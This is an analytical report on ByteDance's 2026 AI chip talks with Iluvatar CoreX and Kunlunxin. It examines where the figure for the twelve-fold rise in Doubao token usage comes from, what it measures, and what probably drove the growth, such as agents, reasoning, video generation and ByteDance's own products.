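# Doubao's twelve-fold rise in inference demand and ByteDance's 2026 chip purchases

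## What are Doubao, tokens and inference, and what was reported in June 2026?

On 15 June 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was in talks to buy AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a chip designer in Shanghai. AI chips are processors made for the arithmetic of AI models. ByteDance was also considering chips from Kunlunxin, the chip unit of the search company Baidu. Reuters did not name its two sources because the talks were not public. They expected most of the Iluvatar chips to be used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, as ByteDance won more customers for its chatbot Doubao. The sources said the details could still change, and none of the companies answered requests for comment. Business Recorder published the Reuters story as *ByteDance in talks with China's Iluvatar CoreX to purchase AI chips* (2026).

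Outlets explained the talks differently. DIGITIMES's *ByteDance in talks for Iluvatar, Baidu Kunlunxin AI chips* attributed them to rising inference demand from Doubao, while The Next Web's *ByteDance is in talks to buy AI chips from China’s Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) took them as a sign of how far ByteDance would go to depend less on the American chipmaker Nvidia. Some coverage also cited a twelve-fold rise in Doubao's traffic, a figure that does not appear in the Reuters story. It refers to the tokens that the Doubao family of models processes, but is easy to mistake for growth in users because ByteDance's chatbot is also called Doubao.

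### The app, the models and the cloud business

The Doubao app is ByteDance's consumer chatbot in China. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that it had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026. The figure probably comes from QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use, which had published the same number a day earlier, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026). The two figures are therefore best treated as one piece of evidence. QuestMobile ranked Doubao sixteenth among all apps in China. The messaging app WeChat was first with 1.154 billion monthly users, and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, had 1.029 billion. Doubao was far ahead of other AI apps. Alibaba's Qwen had 167 million users, and the start-up DeepSeek's app had 130 million.

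By September 2026 Doubao had grown to 419 million monthly users, while Qwen and DeepSeek had fallen to 158 million and 123 million, according to QuestMobile data summarised in 杨's *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026). Doubao's users opened the app an average of 72 times each that month, 6.1% less than a quarter earlier, and spent 132.5 minutes in it, or under two minutes per use, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). The fall in frequency offset much of the gain in users. The best available figure for daily use is older and second-hand. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese business outlet LatePost that more than 200 million people used Doubao each day in the first half of the year. By the same account, the app earned less than one million yuan a day (about $150,000), mostly from commissions on online shopping.

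The Doubao models power the Doubao app, whose name they share, and other products. ByteDance called them Lark until May 2024, when it regrouped them as the "Doubao Model Family", according to China Innovation Watch's *ByteDance's AI Surge* (2024). ByteDance's research team, Seed, uses its own name for the models in English, so Seed2.1 and Doubao 2.1, both announced on 23 June 2026, are the same generation. The family includes models that write text and code, and others that make images, video and sound. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) lists the Doubao app and TRAE, a programming tool, as places where people could use the previous generation, and Volcano Engine as the way outside developers could reach it.

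Volcano Engine, which some English reports spell Volcengine, is ByteDance's cloud business. It rents out computing power and sells access to the Doubao models, so that a bank or a carmaker can send requests to a model from its own software and pay by the amount processed. Caixin's *ByteDance Pulls Ahead in China’s AI Cloud Race* (2025) puts its share of the Chinese market for language models on public clouds at nearly half. *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), from the newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), gives a share of 49.5% for the whole of 2025. 心月 (2026) reported from a Volcano Engine conference that more than 1.1 million companies and individuals were using its model service by June 2026, and that the number of companies each using more than a trillion tokens a year had doubled in six months to 200.

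ByteDance's Volcano Engine also publishes the token figures, and people most often confuse the three things when discussing these figures. The Beijing government's page gives the app's 382 million users and the models' 180 trillion tokens a day in a single sentence, as though the app's users had generated all those tokens. Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*, is more careful and links the growth to demand from businesses. ByteDance separates the app from the cloud when it addresses customers. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) offers the new models to "Doubao and Volcano Engine users", two groups that have different needs and are mostly billed differently.

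In August 2026 ByteDance launched another Doubao product, Doubao Work, an office assistant that carries out tasks for users. It passed 8 million daily users within three months, according to *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026). Since November it has also offered models from the Chinese developers Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, so some of the work done under the Doubao name no longer runs on Doubao models, though the amount is probably small so far.

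### Tokens, inference and training

A token is the unit of text, image or video data that a model reads or produces. Before a model processes text, a program splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. A piece may be a whole word, part of a long word, or a single character. DeepSeek's developer help page, *Token 用量计算*, counts a common Chinese or English word as one token and a single Chinese character as about 0.6 of a token, and notes that the ratio varies between models because each splits text differently. Google's *了解和统计 token 数量* gives a slightly higher count for English, at 100 tokens for 60 to 80 words, and notes that images and other kinds of input also become tokens. One or two tokens per word is a fair rule of thumb for both languages.

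Cloud companies measure a model's work in tokens. They add up the tokens it read and the tokens it produced, as Huawei Cloud's *What Is Token?* describes, and charge by the total. Volcano Engine publishes daily token usage, which is the average number of tokens that ByteDance says its Doubao models read and produce in a day.

Suppose someone in China pastes a 1,000-character letter from a landlord into the Doubao app and adds a 20-character question about what the letter requires. At DeepSeek's ratio, the model reads about 612 tokens. It then produces an answer one token at a time, each time calculating which token should come next and adding it to the text so far. A 300-character answer takes about 180 tokens, bringing the total to 792. Securities Times gives Volcano Engine's list price for the flagship Doubao 2.1 Pro as 6 yuan per million tokens read and 30 yuan per million produced. A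 company buying the same work at that price would pay about 0.009 yuan, or roughly a tenth of a US cent. The answer accounts for less than a quarter of the tokens but about 60% of the price.

Now the user asks a follow-up question, again of 20 characters, or 12 tokens. To understand it, the model also needs the letter, the first question and the first answer, so it takes in about 804 tokens before it produces anything. Token counts can therefore rise much faster than the number of questions. Providers can store and reuse earlier work, and Volcano Engine charges only 1.2 yuan per million tokens reused in this way. Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Google's documentation lists these "thinking" tokens as a separate item in the count, and a user may never see them.

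All of this is inference. Training comes before it and builds or improves a model by adjusting its parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data. A training run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, but then it ends, and its cost is the same whether the finished model answers one question or a trillion. The cost of inference grows with each question. If twice as many people send in letters from their landlords, the company needs roughly twice the computing power to answer them, unless it finds a more efficient way to do so.

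Training and inference are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. ByteDance released Seed2.0 early in 2026 and Seed2.1 in June, so one training run tends to follow another and the chips used for training seldom stand idle for long. Some inference also serves the company's own research rather than the public. ByteDance Seed says that Seed2.1 helps its researchers test models and write training data, in jobs that can last for days. A chip bought for inference could end up doing that work instead of serving the app's users.

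The landlord's letter example also allows a rough estimate of how much of the token figure could come from the app. In September 2026, 419 million people used Doubao an average of 72 times each, or about one billion times a day in total. If each use had involved one question like the first one above, the app would have processed about 0.8 trillion tokens a day, compared with Volcano Engine's June figure of 180 trillion. Even ten such questions per use, which is a lot for two minutes, would account for less than 5% of that figure. The estimate is crude, because a typical request may include a photograph or a long chain of reasoning, and the dates do not quite match. But the gap is wide enough that ordinary chat in the app is unlikely to be the main source of the traffic.

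The same billion questions would cost about 9 million yuan a day at the list price, compared with the income of less than one million that LatePost reported. ByteDance's own costs are presumably lower than what it charges others, and the app doesn't have to use the most expensive model. But the app earns so little per answer that the price of the chips matters a great deal.

### The chip companies

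Nvidia, an American company, makes the best-known AI chips. They are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images and which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia used to dominate the Chinese market. According to the Reuters story, Chinese makers took nearly 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that his company's share there has effectively fallen to zero. Both statements can be true if most of the fall came after 2025, though Huang was making a remark rather than reporting a measurement.

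Huawei, the telecommunications company from Shenzhen, designs AI chips under the name Ascend. Cambricon, in Beijing, designs little besides AI chips. Both already supply ByteDance, and Iluvatar CoreX would become its third major Chinese supplier if the talks succeeded. Press reports tend to call all these products GPUs, but Huawei's and Cambricon's chips are of other designs, so "AI chip" is the safer term.

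Iluvatar CoreX is much smaller. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and reported revenue of one billion yuan (about $148 million) for 2025. One of Reuters' sources said it had until then mainly supplied government projects. Reuters calls it one of China's leading GPU start-ups. Liu (2026), in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*, places it in the second tier of Chinese chipmakers, but cites analysts who thought it the best placed of that group to gain from ByteDance's spending. These descriptions are largely compatible, since Reuters compares the company with other start-ups and Liu compares it with firms the size of Huawei. Its Zhikai chips are for inference and its Tiangai chips are for training. Lv and Chen (2026), in *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say*, heard from people in the industry that the talks covered both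 series, which fits Reuters' report that most of the chips would be used for inference.

Kunlunxin designs chips for Baidu, which competes with ByteDance in chatbots and cloud services. Kunlunxin also sells the chips to other companies, and one of the Reuters sources said that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, is already a customer.

Chinese chips can be used for training as well as inference, although the June reports might suggest otherwise. Yicai's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reported in December that ByteDance had completed the pre-training of one group of its models, Seed-OSS, on chips made in China. ByteDance's choice among the suppliers above was also limited. American export rules restrict which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, and the Chinese government promotes domestic chips to make the country less dependent on foreign ones.

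## Where does the twelve-fold figure come from, and what does it measure?

The twelve-fold figure comes from two numbers that ByteDance published a year apart. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, reported daily token usage of 4 trillion for the Doubao models in December 2024 and more than 50 trillion in December 2025, a 12.5-fold rise. By June 2026, when the chip talks became public, usage had reached 180 trillion tokens a day, or 45 times the December 2024 level.

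### How the figure became attached to the chip talks

The twelve-fold claim comes from an article that the website Startup Fortune published on 15 June, which describes growth from 4 trillion to 50 trillion tokens a day in "roughly eighteen months". The Reuters story about Iluvatar CoreX from the same day, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard also carried, contains no token count. The Startup Fortune article credits Reuters for its news, so a reader could easily take the token numbers for Reuters' own.

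The figures come from Volcano Engine, whose president, Tan Dai, announces the latest daily token usage at its conferences for customers and developers. The 50 trillion figure dates from the December 2025 conference, and TechNode (2025) reported it that month, citing the company. The Financial Times also wrote about ByteDance's AI spending that month, but it is not the source of the twelve-fold comparison. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025), which summarises the Financial Times report, the newspaper compared an older figure of more than 30 trillion with Google's 43 trillion.

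The "eighteen months" is wrong, since the two numbers are twelve months apart. Eighteen months before December 2025 was June 2024, when usage was between 0.12 and 0.5 trillion tokens a day, and growth from that level would have been at least a hundredfold. Startup Fortune probably counted the eighteen months from December 2024 to the date of its article and took the December 2025 figure to be current. But Volcano Engine had already announced 120 trillion on 2 April, and it announced 180 trillion on 23 June, eight days after the article. The mistake made Doubao's growth look much smaller than it was, because the traffic ByteDance had to serve in June 2026 was more than three times what the article implied.

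### The company's series

ByteDance has released a new figure for Doubao's daily token use every few months since it launched the models for businesses in May 2024. At the launch, Tan gave a figure of 120 billion tokens a day, according to Huanqiu's *字节跳动豆包大模型日均处理能力显著,文本与图片生成量庞大* (2024). By late July it was above 500 billion, according to Wan's report from a Volcano Engine event in Chengdu, *火山引擎AI创新巡展大会 携手川渝企业探索AI转型新机遇* (2024). KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025) gives the figures for March and September 2025, and Fortune has the same two.

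A company profile by Contrary Research gives the May 2025 figure of 16.4 trillion. A Volcano Engine announcement, reproduced by datayuan (2025) in *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*, supports it indirectly. The announcement put usage at the end of September more than 80% above that of late May. Adding 80% to 16.4 trillion gives 29.5 trillion, which is consistent with the figure in the title of more than 30 trillion tokens a day.

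| Date | Daily token usage (trillions) | Source | Months to double, since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0.12 (text only) | Huanqiu | – |
| July 2024 | over 0.5 | Wan | about 1 |
| December 2024 | over 4 | Volcano Engine | about 1.5 |
| March 2025 | 12.7 | KrASIA | about 2 |
| May 2025 | 16.4 | Contrary Research | about 5 |
| September 2025 | over 30 | datayuan | about 4.5 |
| December 2025 | over 50 | TechNode | about 3.5 |
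| 2 April 2026 | over 120 | Cheng | about 3 |
| 23 June 2026 | over 180 | Securities Times | about 4.5 |

The last column is approximate because most of the figures are round numbers that usage had recently passed, and some sources give only the month.

CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) fits the series less well. Published on 25 March 2026 and citing LatePost, it put Volcano Engine's daily usage above 100 trillion tokens, more than 60% higher than two months before. Eight days later the company announced 120 trillion. Usage may have passed 100 trillion some time before LatePost reported it. The two figures may also differ in scope, because CnTechPost refers to calls on Volcano Engine's cloud and Cheng refers to the Doubao models as a whole.

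The other figure that doesn't fit comes from an interview with Tan, in which KrASIA describes the 180 trillion as a 50% rise since the end of 2025. That would put usage at 120 trillion by the end of 2025, but the company didn't announce that level until April. Volcano Engine also said in April that usage had doubled in three months, which implies about 60 trillion at the turn of the year, close to December's 50 trillion. The 50% is almost certainly the rise since April.

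### How fast usage grew

Growth rates over different periods are easier to compare as doubling times. A 12.5-fold rise in twelve months is about 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. From December 2025 to June 2026, usage rose 3.6-fold, which is a little under two doublings in just over six months. The doubling time was again a little over three months, so Doubao's traffic grew at nearly the same average rate in the first half of 2026 as in 2025.

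The pace varied within those periods. Usage more than tripled between December 2024 and March 2025, then took around five months to double during the spring and summer. Growth sped up again towards the end of the year, and usage rose by 140% in the roughly fifteen weeks between December and early April. It rose by 50% over the next twelve weeks.

Tan said in June that growth showed no sign of slowing, Securities Times reported. In absolute terms Tan was right, since daily usage rose by about 5 trillion tokens a week both before and after April. Percentage growth appears to have slowed, based on the company's own figures, although rounding could account for part of the difference.

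Absolute growth matters more than the multiple to a company that has to buy chips. The twelve-fold rise in 2025 added 46 trillion tokens to the daily load. The 3.6-fold rise over the next six months added 130 trillion, nearly three times as much in half the time.

In June, Volcano Engine reported a rise of more than ten-fold in a year. The series supports this, showing an 11-fold rise in the thirteen months from May 2025. Coverage of the chip talks should have used this figure, which happens to be close to twelve. The company also advertises a 1,500-fold rise in two years. National Business Daily's *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (2026) shows that this figure comes from dividing 180 trillion by the 0.12 trillion of May 2024, but the two numbers measure different things.

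### What the total counts

The 120 billion tokens in May 2024 counted only text, and Tan gave the number of images separately, at 30 million a day. By 2026 Tan was attributing the growth in tokens partly to video generation, as Cheng reported, so the later totals must include some non-text material. If each of the 30 million images had counted as 4,000 tokens, images would have doubled the starting figure and halved the 1,500-fold rise. The 4,000 is only an illustration, since the number of tokens per image varies between models. It is unclear when ByteDance began adding images and video to the total, and how this affects the comparison between 2024 and 2025.

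Volcano Engine announces only a single total, without separating text from video, tokens read from tokens produced, or outside customers from ByteDance's own products. No outsider audits it. Tan presents it at events meant to win customers, and has called token usage "a core metric for measuring the pace of AI development". The successive announcements agree with one another, which makes careless errors unlikely, but they would also agree if the company used the same generous definition each time.

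The total also counts all tokens equally, though some take much more computing than others. Volcano Engine's list price for Doubao 2.1 Pro is 25 times as high for a newly produced token as for a reused one. Prices don't directly reflect costs, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference in computing.

Agents, models that carry out a task in many steps and reread their own results, use an especially lopsided mix of read, reused and produced tokens. The average price of Doubao 2.1 Pro in coding and agent work is 1.96 yuan per million tokens, according to Zhang in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. If that average combines the list prices for the three kinds of token, at least 84% of the tokens must be reused and at most 2.6% newly produced, because any mix outside those limits would cost more. A customer who moves from short questions to agents could therefore raise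 the token total many times over while increasing the load on the chips much less.

Differences between models also distort the total. In October 2025 Volcano Engine introduced a version of Doubao 1.6 that lets customers choose how long the model reasons before it answers. The company said that on the low setting the model produced 77.5% fewer tokens than before with no loss of quality, so the token count falls even though users get equally good answers. It also released a smaller model, Doubao 1.6 lite, that cost less than half as much to use as the older 1.5 Pro for most requests. The token count doesn't reflect this lower cost per token.

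Token usage rose 11-fold, while the number of people using the Doubao app rose only about 2.5-fold. The app had more than 150 million monthly users in May 2025, according to Contrary Research, and 382 million in the first half of 2026, according to QuestMobile. Even if the app had generated all the tokens, the average user would have needed more than four times as many as a year earlier.

Much of the traffic may not come from Volcano Engine's paying customers either. Securities Times reports that language models on China's public clouds processed a total of 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025. Volcano Engine's share, just under half, comes to about 2.6 trillion tokens a day. The Doubao models averaged a little over 20 trillion a day that year, if usage rose evenly between the company's announcements. The public-cloud count therefore covers a little more than a tenth of Doubao's reported traffic.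 The rest must be ByteDance's own use of its models, or traffic that the public-cloud count leaves out, such as video.

Daily token usage is also an imperfect measure of demand, because it counts only the requests that ByteDance served. If a chip shortage forced the company to limit customers' use, demand would be higher than measured usage. Free or heavily discounted use has the opposite effect, since some of it would disappear at a higher price.

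### Why the national totals do not settle the matter

Official statistics are a possible independent check. Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (2026) reports that China's National Data Administration, which oversees data policy, put national usage at 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 0.1 trillion at the start of 2024. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) gives the same two figures. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports a daily total above 500 trillion for June.

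These totals look odd next to Doubao's figures. The 120 trillion tokens a day that ByteDance announced at the beginning of April would be 86% of the national total for March, while its 180 trillion in June would be only 36% of the total for that month. For both to be right, China's other models together would have had to grow 16-fold in about three months, from 20 trillion tokens a day to 320 trillion, while Doubao grew by half. Even with LatePost's figure of 100 trillion for Doubao in March, the others would have had to grow eight-fold.

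Some of that growth may be real. TechNode notes that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model received 68 times as many token calls in its first week as its predecessor, and that agents were spreading across the industry. But one popular launch can't account for about 280 trillion extra tokens a day, and Doubao was also gaining from the spread of agents.

A better explanation is that the totals count different things. The March figure comes from the National Data Administration. TechNode took the June figure from the Chinese technology site IT Home and describes it as a measure of "aggregate model processing activity", without saying who counted it. The March total may have left out much of what companies run inside their own products, in which case Doubao's 120 trillion was never 86% of it. The June total may have included that work, or counted some tokens twice, once for the company that developed a model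 and again for the cloud that ran it. Officials announced the March total at a press conference, but it may describe an earlier date, when Doubao's usage was lower. ByteDance's figure may also include use outside China, which a national total would presumably exclude.

The public-cloud count averaged 5.3 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and the March 2026 total of 140 trillion a day was 26 times as large. Doubao's usage in March was only about five times its 2025 average. Unless public clouds grew several times faster than Doubao, even the March total must have included a good deal of use outside them.

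*How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), interprets the figures differently. It noted that the known traffic of Chinese cloud platforms fell far short of 140 trillion, and used ByteDance's April announcement to explain the shortfall, with AI-generated video as the main driver. That explanation fits the March total but is hard to reconcile with the June one, which leaves 320 trillion tokens a day to other companies that SUFE had found too small to fill the earlier gap.

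A company's apparent size can change a lot depending on which tokens are counted. The same article puts Google's Gemini models at about 14 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, counting only requests made through the interface for outside developers. The Financial Times figure for Google from about the same time was 43 trillion, probably because it included Google's own products. Doubao's total also appears to include ByteDance's own products. Compared with the 43 trillion figure, ByteDance was somewhat behind Google in the autumn of 2025, but the 14 trillion figure would make it look more than twice Google's size.

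## What made the use of Doubao models grow so fast?

Most of the growth in Doubao's token usage probably came from longer, more automated tasks rather than more users. The app gained users quickly, but not nearly enough to explain an 11-fold rise in tokens in thirteen months. Agents and step-by-step reasoning use far more tokens than ordinary chat. ByteDance seems to generate most of the traffic itself. Video generation earns Volcano Engine a lot of money but probably accounts for only a small share of the tokens. ByteDance publishes no breakdown of token usage, so these explanations rest on estimates.

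### Users, requests and tokens per request

Token usage depends on how many people or companies use the models, how many requests each sends, and how many tokens each request takes. The app's audience grew only about 2.5-fold while token usage rose 11-fold. QuestMobile's figures don't show people opening the app more often, though one visit can include any number of questions.

Software can send requests with nobody at the keyboard. A bank that checks every loan application with a Doubao model is one customer, but it may send a million requests a day. An agent turns a single instruction into dozens of requests, each longer than the one before. The possible causes of growth therefore act on different parts of the total:

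| Possible cause | What it mainly raises |
|---|---|
| Growth of the Doubao app | Users |
| Spring Festival campaign | Users, and requests for a few days |
| Doubao models inside Douyin and other products | Requests |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Tokens per request |
| Agents and coding | Requests and tokens per request |
| Video generation | Tokens per request |
| New business customers | Users and requests |
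| Lower prices | All three, but only for customers who pay |

### The app and ByteDance's other products

Text chat in the app probably accounts for less than 5% of Doubao's tokens, by the rough estimate from the landlord's letter. But people also send photographs, speak to the app and switch on reasoning. 高 and 陈 (2026) put the cost of text chat at a few hundredths of a yuan per user per day in their LatePost article, *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*. Reasoning, image recognition and voice or video calls cost several times to dozens of times as much. They estimated that the app used tens of millions of yuan's worth of computing a day in May 2026.

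Dividing that cost by a price per token gives a rough token count. Huanqiu reported that in June 2025 Volcano Engine charged 0.8 yuan per million tokens read and 8 yuan per million produced for Doubao 1.6. For a request like the landlord's letter, that averages about 2.4 yuan per million tokens. At this price, 20 million to 90 million yuan a day would buy 8 to 37 trillion tokens, or roughly 5% to 20% of the June total.

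The true share could be outside that range, because 高 and 陈 estimated it from list prices, profit margins and users' habits rather than ByteDance's accounts. They also assumed that each daily user spends 15 to 20 minutes in the app, but QuestMobile's September figures imply about nine minutes if 200 million people used it on a typical day.

The Spring Festival campaign is easier to rule out as a main cause. Chinese technology companies compete for new users around the holiday, and National Business Daily described the televised gala of February 2026 in a headline as a major test for ByteDance's AI. Based on LatePost's growth figure, Doubao's usage rose from around 60 trillion tokens a day a few weeks before the holiday to 120 trillion at the start of April. Even 100 million new users, each asking ten questions a day like the one about the letter, would have added 0.8 trillion tokens a day,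 little more than 1% of the rise. Usage also kept climbing until June, long after any holiday surge would have faded.

Douyin could matter more, because it has over a billion monthly users. If a Doubao model read 10,000 tokens a day for each of them, for example to answer searches or check uploaded videos, it would process about 10 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance doesn't disclose how much work its models do inside Douyin, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a company with a huge audience could add a lot of traffic without anyone opening the chatbot.

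A model can be on many devices without being used heavily. Securities Times reported in June that more than 700 million devices, including over 7 million cars, carried Doubao models. If each device used 1,000 tokens a day, together they would use only about 0.7 trillion tokens a day.

### Reasoning and agents

Reasoning makes answers longer. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its 180-token answer about the landlord's letter, the total rises from 792 tokens to 2,792, or about 3.5-fold. At Doubao 2.1 Pro's list price, the cost rises more than seven-fold, because tokens the model writes cost five times as much as tokens it reads.

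With Doubao 1.6, Volcano Engine also began to charge the same price per token whether or not the model reasoned at length, according to Huanqiu. Customers still paid for the extra tokens, but no longer at a higher rate, which probably encouraged them to use reasoning more. The effect is limited because switching reasoning on raises a customer's token use only once, and the adjustable version that Volcano Engine introduced in October 2025 let customers shorten the reasoning again.

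Agents can increase token use much further because they reread their earlier work at every step. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each of 50 steps, it reads everything so far, produces 300 tokens, and receives 700 tokens of results from a tool such as a test program. By the end, the model has read about 2.2 million tokens and produced 15,000. Together, that is about 2,800 times as many tokens as the question about the letter used.

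At Doubao 2.1 Pro's list price, the same task costs 3.45 yuan, only about 380 times as much as the letter, because about 96% of its tokens are reused and billed at the lowest rate. The average is 1.54 yuan per million tokens, not far from the 1.96 yuan that Zhang reported for coding and agent work. Doubling the task's length to 100 steps roughly triples the tokens read, to 7 million.

Real tasks can run much longer than 50 steps. In one test, Doubao 2.1 Pro worked on a chip design for nearly 18 hours, through nine rounds of revision, according to 心月 (2026), in *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景*. Zhang reported that the result was 1,303 lines of design code. In another demonstration, more than 500 agents built a virtual city together and called tools over a thousand times. Both were showcases at a sales event, so they show what the model can do rather than how customers typically use it.

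Agents became popular in China in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free program that lets users choose a model to carry out tasks on their computers. In March CnTechPost, citing LatePost, linked Volcano Engine's higher revenue target to new models and the popularity of agent products. By June Volcano Engine had its own agent workspace for businesses, called ArkClaw. Doubao's usage rose by 140% between December and early April, as agents were becoming popular. But the Spring Festival campaign and the launch of a new video model fell in the same months, so timing alone can't separate their effects.

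SUFE cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, which found that programming grew from 11% of usage to more than half. Doubao's mix of uses could be quite different, since OpenRouter handles only about 3 trillion tokens a day and many of its users are developers outside China.

ByteDance's own account gives a reason to doubt that outside programmers drove the growth. *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS race* (Cheng, 2026), an interview with Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, described coding as a gap in ByteDance's range that Doubao 2.1 Pro filled. (MaaS, model-as-a-service, means selling access to models.) Tan said ByteDance had "truly earned a seat at the table" in coding with this model. Volcano Engine launched it on the day it announced 180 trillion tokens, so the model that Tan considered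 good enough for coding arrived after the growth.

### Video generation

ByteDance's video models are called Seedance. Volcano Engine charges for them by the token, using a rule that Atlas Cloud, a company that resells access to AI models, restates in *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*:

tokens = (seconds of input video + seconds of output video) × width × height × frames per second ÷ 1,024

The rule amounts to one token for every block of 32 by 32 pixels in each frame. A video made from a written description at 1,280 by 720 pixels (720p) and 24 frames a second therefore takes 21,600 tokens for each second of footage, the same figure that appears in Segmind's *How Video Token Pricing Actually Works*. A 30-second clip takes 648,000 tokens, about as many as 800 questions like the one about the landlord's letter.

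Volcano Engine's own example is slightly lower, at 308,880 tokens for 15 seconds, or 20,592 a second, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026). A frame of 1,248 by 704 pixels produces exactly that rate, so the difference is probably due to frame size.

To use 180 trillion tokens a day, people would have to make about 278 million of these 30-second clips daily, more than one for each of the app's 200 million daily users. If professionals each made 100 clips a day, it would take 2.8 million of them to reach that total. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so by the same rule 31 million 4K clips would be enough, but that is still a very large number for a format that mainly interests film-makers.

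Sales figures suggest that video played a much smaller role. Seedance 2.0 costs 46 yuan per million tokens, or 28 yuan when the customer supplies a video to edit, TechNode (2026) reported. 高 and 陈 put Seedance's revenue at more than one billion yuan a month, mostly from businesses. At those prices, one billion yuan buys 0.7 to 1.2 trillion tokens a day, well under 1% of Doubao's total. Discounts would raise that share somewhat, while lower revenue would reduce it. Tan said a week later that Seedance's revenue was lower than rumoured, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026).

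Tan has also said that Seedance accounts for more than half of this year's growth in Volcano Engine's model services. Tan was probably talking about revenue, in which case Seedance could still account for a tiny share of tokens. Video tokens sell for 23 times as much as the same number of tokens of agent work, so video could bring in half the revenue with only about 4% of the tokens sold.

Sales don't include the videos that ByteDance makes for its own apps or gives away. But it would take an enormous number of these to change the conclusion, and they would be very expensive to make. 高 and 陈 estimated that servers and inference cost about 30% of Seedance's revenue. If video made up half of Doubao's tokens, computing for it would cost ByteDance about 1.2 billion yuan a day. Over a year, that is more than twice the company's reported capital spending for 2026.

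The timing also makes video a doubtful explanation for the growth. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February, but in early March only its own teams and a few invited companies could use the model through Volcano Engine. Other businesses got wider access on 2 April, the day Volcano Engine announced the figure of 120 trillion tokens. Use grew more slowly in percentage terms after that date than before it. Seedance 2.5, the first version to make 30-second clips in one go, was due in July, so it can't explain the June figure.

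The case for video as a cause of the growth relies partly on SUFE's claim that a single AI-generated video can take tens of millions of tokens. Under Volcano Engine's rule, ten million tokens are enough for nearly eight minutes of 720p footage. A typical clip doesn't need that many, but a short film might, especially if its makers discard many attempts.

The 180 trillion total probably includes some video, but ByteDance has not published a definition of it and may count video tokens differently for billing.

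### Prices

Volcano Engine made its language models much cheaper in 2025, then charged more for new ones in 2026. When it launched Doubao 1.6 in June 2025, it put the model's overall cost of use at a third of its earlier reasoning model's. The price of Doubao 2.0 Pro below comes from an unofficial list, *豆包 API*. The last column shows what a thousand questions like the one about the landlord's letter would cost at each price.

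| Model | Launch | Yuan per million tokens read | Yuan per million tokens produced | Yuan per 1,000 letter questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.6 | June 2025 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | Early 2026 | 3.2 | 16 | 4.8 |
| Doubao 2.1 Turbo | June 2026 | 3 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | June 2026 | 6 | 30 | 9.1 |

Growth did not obviously speed up after the 2025 price cut or slow after the 2026 price rise, as it should have if low prices had been the main cause. Usage took about five months to double in the spring of 2025, before the cut, and about four and a half months in the summer after it. Between December 2025 and June 2026, usage more than tripled, although the flagship model had become more expensive. The price of Doubao 2.1 Pro had no effect on that growth, because Volcano Engine introduced the model on the day it announced the June total.

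Customers may still care about price. The newer models can do more, older and cheaper ones remained on sale, and customers may get discounts. Tan argues that customers compare the price with what the work used to cost. In Tan's example, a second of advertising footage that once cost 100 yuan to film costs a few yuan with Seedance. Prices also affect ByteDance's own use less, because the company pays only the cost of the computing.

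### How much do outside customers use?

Volcano Engine often cites the number of companies that have each used more than a trillion tokens. It counted 100 at the end of 2025, 140 in April 2026 and 200 in June. Tan told Cheng that almost none of the original 100 have left. Token use grew faster, rising 3.6-fold while the number of these companies doubled.

The threshold is also low compared with Doubao's total traffic. A company that uses a trillion tokens in a year averages 2.7 billion a day, so 200 companies at that level would use about 0.55 trillion a day, or 0.3% of the total. Some of them may use far more. 心月 describes the threshold as annual usage, while Cheng describes it as a cumulative total, which a customer could eventually reach without using tokens any faster.

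The public-cloud count is more useful. Volcano Engine's share of it in 2025 was about 2.6 trillion tokens a day, which would mean that outside customers accounted for a little more than a tenth of Doubao's usage.

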